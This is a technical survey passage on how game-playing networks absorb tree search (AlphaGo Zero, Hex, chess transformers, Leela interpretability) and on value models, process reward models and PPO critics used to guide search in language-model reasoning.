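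## How much of the search the network absorbs

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to produce the moves that its searches had found. At the end of the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues tested how well it did this by having it play without search, always choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 with its full search running on 176 GPUs, so the network alone would win about 37 percent of games against it. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185.

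The 2016 AlphaGo's policy network was rated 1,517 without search, on a scale that gave the Fan Hui version almost the same rating as the scale used here. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated about 1,500 points higher without search, partly because it had a better design. The benefit of search did not shrink, however, since search added about 1,600 points to the 2016 policy network, with the help of the value network and rollouts, and 2,130 to AlphaGo Zero's network.

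### Why a gap remains

A search only has to find a good move in one position, while the network has to handle every position with the same weights. A larger network has more capacity to treat positions differently. In the chess experiments described below, increasing the network from 9 million to 270 million weights raised its rating by 274 points with the same training data.

The network also does the same amount of computation for every move. AlphaGo Zero's larger network passed each position through 40 blocks of layers, whether the right move was obvious or depended on a long sequence. A search runs the network many times for one move. Whether a ladder in Go works, for example, can depend on a stone at the far end of the board, dozens of moves away. A search can play the ladder out, but the network has to recognize the answer in a single pass. (A language model can lengthen its computation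 by writing out its reasoning.)

Even a network that matched its search perfectly would soon fall behind again, because the next search uses the improved network. In Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments, the network caught up with the search it had imitated, but the next search was much stronger because it used that network. The gap closes for good only when search no longer finds better moves than the network does alone.

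### Exchanging training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size, so he used it to set the rating of perfect play at 0, which his best agents reached.

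With a search of 64 positions per move, each tenfold increase in training computation raised an agent's strength by about 500 Elo points, until the agent approached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Jones points out that the same odds arise when each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. He suggests that the number of strategies available to an agent might be proportional to its computation, but says the match could be a coincidence.

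He then took agents trained on the 9-by-9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 positions per move. At equal strength, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much computation at play time, until only the current position was left to evaluate. If T is the training computation and S the computation per move, agents of equal strength therefore satisfy roughly

T^1.18 · S = constant

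because 10^1.18 is about 15. At this rate, an agent that needs 225 units of computation per move could play equally well with one unit after 100 times as much training.

Training happens once and takes computation T, while search takes computation S on every move, so the total over n moves is T + n · S. Under the relation above, the total for a given strength is lowest when T = 1.18 · n · S, with about 54 percent of the computation going to training and 46 percent to search. An agent that will play more moves should therefore be trained for longer and search less on each move.

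Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

These boards were small enough for agents to learn perfect play, so the exchange rate may not hold in larger games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grew similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also small games. In chess, networks still gain a great deal from search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained on limited hardware that was rated 1,658 using the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, distilled from the full one,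 reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distill Stockfish, which relies on deep search, into a network that plays without searching. The network was a transformer, the kind behind most language models. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict the evaluation from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without examining any replies.

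The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It reached only 2,299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs would play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ratings from the two groups of opponents may also not be comparable.

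They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. In the table, a program using the value network alone looks one move ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the move with the best evaluation. With search, AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
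|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The 270-million-weight transformer scored 2,299 in this tournament, 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Stockfish would therefore win about eleven games for each one it lost. Making the network deeper helped only up to a point. Smaller test networks, all with the same number of weights, solved 55 percent of chess puzzles with two layers, 81 percent with 16 and 80 percent with 32.

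The transformer had trouble finishing won games. A forced checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the program could switch between plans without completing either. It also could not detect draws by repetition, because its input contains only the current position. Ruoss and colleagues added workarounds for both problems. When the network gave its top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The rating against humans therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search.

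Some chess positions seem to require long calculation but don't. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network without search finding the only drawing move in a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break however long it tries.

Newer networks have narrowed the gap to search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-weight network on Leela's self-play games, played by an earlier network that searched 600 positions per move. The new design lets the network match how strongly squares influence one another to how chess pieces move. Playing from its policy alone, the network reached a rating of 2,374 and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move of the largest DeepMind transformer, which reached 2,299. Using its value output to look one move ahead raised its rating to 2,466. In the full Leela program,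 the new network added more than 100 points over an older network of similar size, so play with search improved as well.

These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the DeepMind transformers against Stockfish and rated them between 2,403 and 2,584. The 136-million-weight version rated higher than the largest one. The paper also tested ChessLFM, a chess network that gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. The three CHSM8 networks, which did not search, scored between 48 and 60 percent against it.

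Puzzle accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well a system plays full games. The largest DeepMind transformer solved 95.4 percent of the test puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 percent, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one form of further self-play training raised a network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9 percent, without making it measurably stronger.

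### Future moves inside Leela's network

A network that plays this well in a single pass might have learned to look ahead internally, or it might recognize patterns that usually call for a certain move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in a Leela policy network, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were more likely to require looking ahead.

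In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both boards, then reran it on the original, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

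Replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move (log(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p) by an average of 1.88, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square where the boards differed, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

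A transformer passes information between squares through *attention weights*. In one part of layer 12, Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight that passed information from the second move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights in that part to zero had a much smaller effect. A small classifier trained on the network's activations also predicted the player's second move correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a classifier trained on a network with random weights.

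These results show that information about a later move affects the choice of the first one, but not that the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. The puzzles are also unusual because in 83 percent of them the opponent's reply lands on the square where the player has just moved, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 positions in which the network divided its probability about equally between two first moves. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network favor the other line, which suggests that later moves in both lines affect the choice. A classifier also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although it identified the fourth only slightly better than chance.

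Even this evidence does not settle whether the network searches. A network that has seen many similar combinations could store a sacrifice, a recapture and a checkmate as one pattern. The mating square would be part of that pattern, so patching it would still change the first move. Cruz found that some of the same attention weights responded to similar arrangements of squares different numbers of moves ahead, so the mechanism is at least partly general. But he concludes that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

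### Correct moves that the network discards

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which a newer Leela network could give checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and preferred another move, at 35.8 percent. When the researchers removed one of the network's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the mating move's probability rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defense.

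Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such errors are common. They took the network Jenner and colleagues had studied and converted the activations after each layer directly into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Of these puzzles, 87 percent involved sacrifices, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar results on these puzzles, so information about later moves was still present and still affected the output.

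Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It now found the correct move in 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The training target did not cause the network's mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the 8,648 puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of the visits went to the correct move. Positions like these had probably not come up in training, where a preference for safe moves usually works well. The network's value output rated the correct move above the one the network chose in 97 percent of the puzzles, so looking one move ahead would usually have exposed the mistake. The full Leela program found the correct moves with enough simulations, but it needed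 fewer when it took its priors from the second-to-last layer.

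## Value estimates for unfinished text

Unlike Leela's network, an ordinary language model has no value output. Its token probabilities show how likely it is to write a given piece of text, which can be very different from how likely the finished answer is to be right. To search over text the way AlphaZero searches over moves, researchers have to decide what counts as a move and train a model to evaluate unfinished answers.

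### Tokens, sentences and blocks

Researchers who apply tree search to text have to choose what counts as a move, which the rules of Go already define. Their choice determines the depth and width of the tree. The table shows three options for an answer of 16,384 tokens.

| Action | Levels in the tree | Possible actions at each level |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 16,384 | Every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 |
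| A sentence of 32 tokens | 512 | Too many to list |
| A block of 4,096 tokens | 4 | Too many to list |

When each action is a token, the search has a complete list of moves and an exact prior for each, as in Go. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) built such a search, PPO-MCTS, in *Don't throw away your value model!*. It considers only the most probable tokens at each position and runs new simulations for every token it writes. At 50 simulations per token, a 100-token reply needs about 5,000 evaluations.

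Treating each sentence as one action makes the tree much shallower, but 32 tokens with only two plausible choices each can form about 4.3 billion sentences, so the search has to sample a few from the policy. In 2024, Chen, Liao and colleagues used reasoning steps as actions in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*. Their trees were at most eight steps deep, and at answer time the search tried up to five continuations of each partial solution.

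Sampled steps also need a different prior. The probability of a whole step is the product of its token probabilities, so long steps look unlikely. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token step has a probability of 10.7 percent and a 20-token step 1.2 percent. Chen and colleagues instead used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both steps. These priors don't have to add up to 1, so the exploration constant doesn't have quite the same meaning as in Go.

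Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections before they answer, and it is hard to say where one step ends. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses blocks of a fixed length, and found that 4,096 tokens worked best. The search evaluates an answer only a few times, so the value model adds less than 1 percent to the computation. But if the policy goes wrong in the first line of a block, the search can only keep or discard the whole block.

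### Three kinds of scorer

An *outcome model* predicts whether a finished answer is right. It can replace a verifier, which usually needs the known solution and so can't check answers to new questions. A *process reward model* (PRM) predicts whether a step is right, given the problem and the steps before it. A *value model* predicts how often a particular policy will reach the right answer if it continues from a given unfinished answer.

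Researchers often confuse process reward models (PRMs) with value models because both score partial answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) says that a PRM assesses the current step, while a value model predicts future success. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the two could be unrelated.

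Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a model starts with "1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10". Every step is right, so a PRM should give each a high score. But if the model continues this way and makes a mistake in 2 percent of additions, it will get through the remaining 96 without error 14 percent of the time, so the value of this prefix is 0.14. For a model that makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of additions, the value of the same prefix is 0.91.

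The two can also disagree in the other direction. If the model writes that the numbers form 49 pairs with a sum of 101 each, the step is wrong because there are 50 pairs, so a PRM should give it a low score. But if the model corrects this mistake in 80 percent of its attempts, the value is still about 0.8.

Value estimates are more useful for search because they estimate the final result of continuing, while PRM scores are more useful for finding errors in an argument. They also need to be combined differently to score a whole solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that one step is right. Multiplying value estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would give 0.27, but the last estimate already takes the earlier steps into account, so the estimated chance of success is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on estimated success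 rates, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for models trained on judgments of each step.

### Counting successful completions

The first widely used PRMs learned from human judgments of each step. According to *StepWiser* (2025), a PRM trained this way in 2023 was better than an outcome model at choosing among several answers, but paying people to label every step is too expensive for larger and harder datasets.

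Math-Shepherd (2023) and OmegaPRM (2024) replaced the human labels with rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions with the right final answer becomes the step's score. OmegaPRM saves computation by using binary search to find the first error, so it tests about four steps of a 16-step solution instead of all 16.

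This procedure estimates a value, even though researchers used it to train PRMs. The estimate is unbiased for the policy that writes the completions, but it is noisy. For a true success rate p and n completions, the standard error is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and eight completions, this is about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 completions.

Comparing two prefixes is harder still. If one leads to success 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and each is completed eight times, the better prefix will have more successes in 56 percent of comparisons, the worse one will have more in 26 percent, and the rest will be ties.

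Zhang and colleagues also tested *hard labels*, which count a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. A step with a 10 percent success rate then has a 57 percent chance of being labeled correct, whether it is a correct step in a difficult problem or a wrong step from which the model occasionally recovers. Requiring more successes made the resulting PRMs worse. *SCAN* (2025) names label noise and the computation needed for the completions as the two main problems.

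### What the labels teach a model

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared PRMs trained on different labels. They trained two of the PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, using labels from counting completions for one and a large language model's judgments of each step for the other. They tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight answers and on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions.

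| Training labels | Samples | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Counting, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Qwen's counted labels was the best at choosing answers, while the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors. This is to be expected if counting trains a value model. On the difficult Omni-MATH problems, the model trained on Qwen's counted labels marked only 54.4 percent of correct solutions as error-free, compared with 95.4 percent for the model trained on the judge's labels. A correct step in a hard problem often has a low value, so a value model can easily flag it as an error. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data did not have this problem,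 marking 95.0 percent of correct solutions as error-free, but it found very few errors.

Some test solutions reached the right answer through a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8 percent of these cases, while the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the counted labels and the judge agreed on the location of the error. A PRM trained on the remaining data, about 40 percent of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for majority voting. None of the four PRMs in the table had beaten majority voting.

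These results show that success rates are poor labels for whether a step is correct. They may still be suitable targets for a value model, although the noise affects both uses.

### Learning from final results

A value network can also learn from single results, as AlphaGo Zero's did, with training doing the averaging. AlphaMath adds a small output layer, called a *value head*, to the language model, so the policy and the value estimate share nearly all their weights. The head starts with random weights and predicts values near 0, so the information in the first round of search comes mainly from finished solutions, which count as +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The search passes these results back up the tree and averages them at each node. The value head learns to predict the averages, and the policy learns to write the correct solutions that the search found.

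Chen and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, using about 15,000 mathematics problems with known answers but no worked solutions. They built ten trees per problem in each round. The table shows how the final 7-billion-parameter model did on MATH, a set of competition problems. In step-level beam search, the model samples five next steps for each partial solution, and the program keeps those with the highest value estimates.

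| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Beam search keeping one partial solution | 62.8% | 3.1 |
| Beam search keeping three | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| Tree search with 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 |

Majority voting, which uses no value estimate, could provide most of the gain over the policy alone. Keeping three partial solutions added another 4.5 percentage points, but it also meant considering up to 15 candidate steps at a time. The solutions averaged only two to four steps, so a deep search had little room to help.

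The value head also overrated some wrong solutions. On the test problems, its estimates for wrong solutions clustered near −1 and +1. A search that keeps the highest-rated candidates will keep many of the wrong solutions rated near +1.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate value model for long answers without labeling any steps. They had four language models write 14 partial answers to each problem, cut each one at four random points, and had a small reasoning model finish it once from each cut. The value model learned to predict whether the result would be correct, wrong or unfinished at the length limit. Each prefix has only one noisy result, but the dataset has 2.5 million prefixes, and training also uses the prefixes that end at each token of the completions. The value model estimates the small model's chance of success, although Wang and colleagues also used it to guide larger models.

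### Reusing the critic from reinforcement learning

Some training methods produce a value model as a by-product. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which was the standard algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences, trains a value network, or *critic*, alongside the policy. Developers usually discarded the critic after training. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the critic is well suited to guiding a search because it has learned to evaluate unfinished text that the same policy will continue.

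PPO-MCTS uses the policy's probabilities as priors in PUCT and the critic to evaluate new positions. AlphaGo Zero starts untried moves at a value of 0, but PPO's values can be in the tens, so with that setting the search could keep returning to the first token it had tried. Liu and colleagues therefore started each untried token at its parent's value.

One test was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse. Compared with sampling from the same policy, the search raised the share of successful continuations by 34 percentage points for positive texts and 26 for negative ones. Sampling 50 continuations and using the critic to choose one helped little or not at all. In conversations with a chatbot, the search raised the win rate in human evaluations by 5 percentage points. These tasks suit a critic because a few words often reveal the tone of a text. An early mistake in a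 long calculation can be much harder to detect.

### How well critics rank reasoning steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested critics on mathematical reasoning. They estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 completions, with a standard error of at most 0.03. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of the training, the critic did little better than the 20 percent expected by chance. Averaging the results of a few completions from each step identified the best one much more reliably, so the differences in value between steps were large enough to detect.

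The critics explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in results, which made them seem well trained by the usual measure. A critic can achieve this without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that only distinguishes the two kinds of problem explains 81 percent of the variance, but it can't rank two steps in the same solution.

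The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorized the beginnings of solutions, which are similar across training examples, and failed to generalize to the more varied later steps. Estimates from completions became more accurate toward the end because the outcome was less uncertain.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the average result of nine completions from each step. With the other settings unchanged, a 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, although each training round took up to twice as long. The average of nine completions still has a standard error of up to 0.17. These errors average out over many training updates, but they matter more in a search that picks the highest estimate.

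### Repairs for long answers

In 2025, researchers at ByteDance investigated why PPO failed when models wrote long reasoning before answering. PPO combines the critic's estimates V into an advantage for each token:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The reward r is 0 until the answer ends. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage depends on the final result rather than on the critic's estimates along the way.

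*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes of the collapse. One is that developers often start the critic from a reward model trained to score only finished answers. Such a model tends to give the beginning of an answer a low score because the answer is incomplete. The scores rise as the answer continues, so the early tokens appear to be improving it, and training favors them over later ones. Answers became shorter and less accurate.

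The other cause was λ, which developers usually set to 0.95, including when calculating the critic's own training targets. The final reward's influence then shrinks by 5 percent with each token back from the end of the answer. At 100 tokens back it is 0.6 percent, and at 1,000 it is practically zero, so in a long answer the critic learns mostly from its own earlier guesses.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy. They set λ to 1 in the critic's targets, so that it was trained on the final result, as AlphaGo Zero's value estimate was. They kept a lower λ for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5.6 to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

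One comparison suggests that the repaired critic's estimates within an answer were useful. If the policy's λ is also 1, the estimates for later tokens cancel out, and the advantage is the final result minus the estimate for the current token. Accuracy was 29.4 percent with that setting and 41.9 percent with a λ of 0.99, which includes the later estimates.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a λ that increases with the length of the answer, along with several changes unrelated to the critic. Its model scored 60 on AIME 2024, while DAPO, a strong method without a critic, scored 50. The score fell to 11 without the initial training of the critic, and to 33 without separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the critic's contribution alone, because removing either of two changes unrelated to the critic also lowered the score by 5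 or 6 points.

### Critics in 2026

The ByteDance results measure the trained policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the critic. Newer work compares critics directly with completions and still finds large errors. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that PPO critics' estimates regularly collapse to a simple baseline that gives no useful guidance. *TPPO* (2026) shows solutions in which the critic's value rises where the value estimated from completions falls, or the reverse.

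A larger critic may not be more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one fixed policy, with ten training runs at each size. The average error was similar at every size, but it varied considerably between runs of the same size.

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic does too little computation because it produces its estimate in a single pass through the network. They cite a proof that some value functions are probably too complex for any network of this kind. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it doesn't establish that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are also too complex. Go networks also evaluate positions in a single pass, and their estimates are usually good enough to guide a search.

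An alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. Even GPT-5 gave poor estimates when it was given too little information about the policy. The new critic was more accurate than ordinary critics, and policies trained with it eventually did better on mathematics problems.

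Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation critics need. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates values from the policy's own internal activations, which avoids running a second large model. An unreliable critic can be worse than none. In *LightningRL* (2026), adding a critic when training a model that writes many tokens at once lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 90.3 to 80.7 percent.

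This computation matters even more in search than in training. If a critic writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each evaluation, a search with 40 simulations uses 12,000 tokens on evaluations alone, which the policy could have used to write additional complete answers.

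## Searching at answer time with a language model

A program that searches over text could instead use its computation to generate many complete answers and choose one by best-of-N or majority voting. Search is therefore worth using only if it does better than these methods with the same amount of computation. Many published comparisons give search more computation than the other methods.

### Beam search and tree search

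*Beam search* works in rounds. Suppose the program generates four blocks of text per round. The policy writes four different openings, the value model scores them, and the program keeps the best two. The policy then writes two continuations of each, and the program again keeps the best two of the four. This continues until the answers are complete. In general, if the policy writes N blocks per round and w continuations of each partial answer, the program keeps N/w partial answers after every round.

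The policy writes about as much text this way as it would for N separate answers, but it ends with only N/w answers. With N = 256 and w = 2, the final vote has 128 answers instead of 256, so these answers have to be good enough to make up for having fewer votes.

Unlike beam search, which can't return to a block it has dropped, MCTS keeps every branch in its tree and can go back to one that looked bad at first. When each action is a sentence and a simulation reaches a new leaf, the policy writes several possible next sentences and the value network scores them. The program rescales the sentences' probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them as priors. After a set number of simulations, it adds one sentence to the answer and starts a new search from there. Most of the sentences the policy writes don't appear in the answer.

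Researchers measure computation by counting finished answers, tokens or seconds, and the choice of unit can determine which method looks better. If a beam search writes eight candidates for each step it keeps, one finished answer takes about as much text as eight answers written separately. The value model also has to read the candidates, and token counts don't include that work.

### The first wave

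Tree of Thoughts and RAP, both from 2023, searched without training a value model. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model proposed several next steps and then rated them itself. RAP had the model predict the situation after each step and ran MCTS on these predictions. In 2024, Wan, Feng and colleagues introduced TS-LLM, which combined AlphaZero's search with a learned value network. They also proposed using the search to train the language model, as AlphaZero does. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports that TS-LLM clearly outperformed standard ways of generating text when it used 5 to 15 simulations and about 500 tokens. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites applications of tree search in fields including machine translation, hardware design and automated machine learning.

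In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate the scorer has to be for tree search to be useful. They had CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter language model, write SQL database queries, and Python programs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Best-of-N, with N = 5, wrote five complete programs and returned the one with the highest score. Tree search built a program one line or clause at a time, and completed each partial program several times to score it.

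They first tested an artificial scorer that was given the right answer but reversed its score in a chosen share of cases. Tree search consistently did worse than the simpler methods when this scorer was right 80 percent of the time or less, and started to beat them at 90 percent.

One likely reason is that a search relies on the scorer many times. If a search has to make four correct choices in a row and the scorer gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it gets all four right in only 41 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent if the scorer is right 90 percent of the time. Best-of-N, by contrast, makes a single choice among finished programs.

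Real scorers were less accurate. Given one correct and one wrong query, CodeLlama scored the correct one higher 58 percent of the time on Spider, a standard set of database questions, and 49 percent of the time on Bird, a harder set. Running the queries and giving CodeLlama the results raised these figures to 84 and 80 percent. When Chen and colleagues also trained CodeLlama as a scorer, it reached 88.5 and 85.1 percent, both below 90. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with different scorers.

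| Scorer | Spider, best of five | Spider, tree search | Bird, best of five | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CodeLlama | 61.5% | 56.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Trained CodeLlama with query results | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Without any scorer, CodeLlama's most likely query was right 62.3 percent of the time on Spider and 16.0 percent on Bird, which was better than choosing with the weaker scorer. When query results were used, tree search on Bird took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for best-of-five, and was less accurate. Even with a perfect scorer, tree search led by only 2 to 5 percentage points on these questions, and the difference on Bird could be due to chance.

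### Value-guided search

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a value model that matched its policy better because it learned from the policy's own completions. The training data covered about 45,000 mathematics problems, excluding those where all 56 completions had failed. The value model has 1.5 billion parameters and started as a copy of the small DeepSeek reasoning model that wrote the completions. Training took 24 hours on 128 GPUs.

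Value-guided search is a beam search that writes two continuations of each partial answer, in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a large compute budget, the program runs several smaller beam searches in parallel, so that the answers don't all start with the same few openings. It then takes a *weighted majority vote*, in which each answer counts in proportion to its value estimate. If three answers are 12, with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and one is 15, with a value of 0.9, the result is 15, because the values for 12 add up to only 0.5.

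Wang and colleagues tested the search on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school competitions, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), 120 problems in total. They measured the budget as the number of full-length answers the policy could have written instead. All three policies were DeepSeek reasoning models.

| Policy's parameters | Budget | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Value-guided search |
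|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

For the smallest policy, value-guided search is 6.0 percentage points better than majority voting. The weighted vote alone accounts for 3.5 of these points, and it uses the value model only on finished answers. Search adds the other 2.5 points, which is three problems out of 120. (The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7 percent, but its results table gives 256.)

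With the largest policy, the search's average lead over majority voting nearly disappears. The search scored about 6 points higher on AIME 2024 and HMMT 2024 and 1 point higher on HMMT 2025, but 7.4 points lower on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the text they used to train the value model.

Wang and colleagues also tested the search with blocks chosen at random instead of by value, keeping everything else the same, including the weighted vote. Accuracy was lower at every budget, which supports using value estimates during the search. But the improvement also depends on the vote, since they saw no such benefit from searching when the program returned the finished answer with the highest value.

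The comparison with majority voting doesn't use quite equal amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds less than 1 percent, but they count each evaluation as if the model processed a single token, when it actually has to read the whole block. If every token is counted, a value model as large as the policy needs about as many arithmetic operations to read a block as the policy needs to write it. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, the value model adds about 11 percent. Reading a block still takes much less time than writing it, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished block at once.

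Weighted voting also requires running the value model on every answer, so the 2.5-point gain over weighted voting is the fairest measure of what search contributed. The extra computation could instead have generated more answers for plain majority voting, but with 256 votes already, these would probably have changed few results.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding reasoning that runs too long. Up to half of the small policy's responses reached the 16,384-token limit, often without a final answer. The value model had learned to predict this outcome, so the search could drop blocks that seemed to lead to it. With search, the average response was 12 percent shorter.

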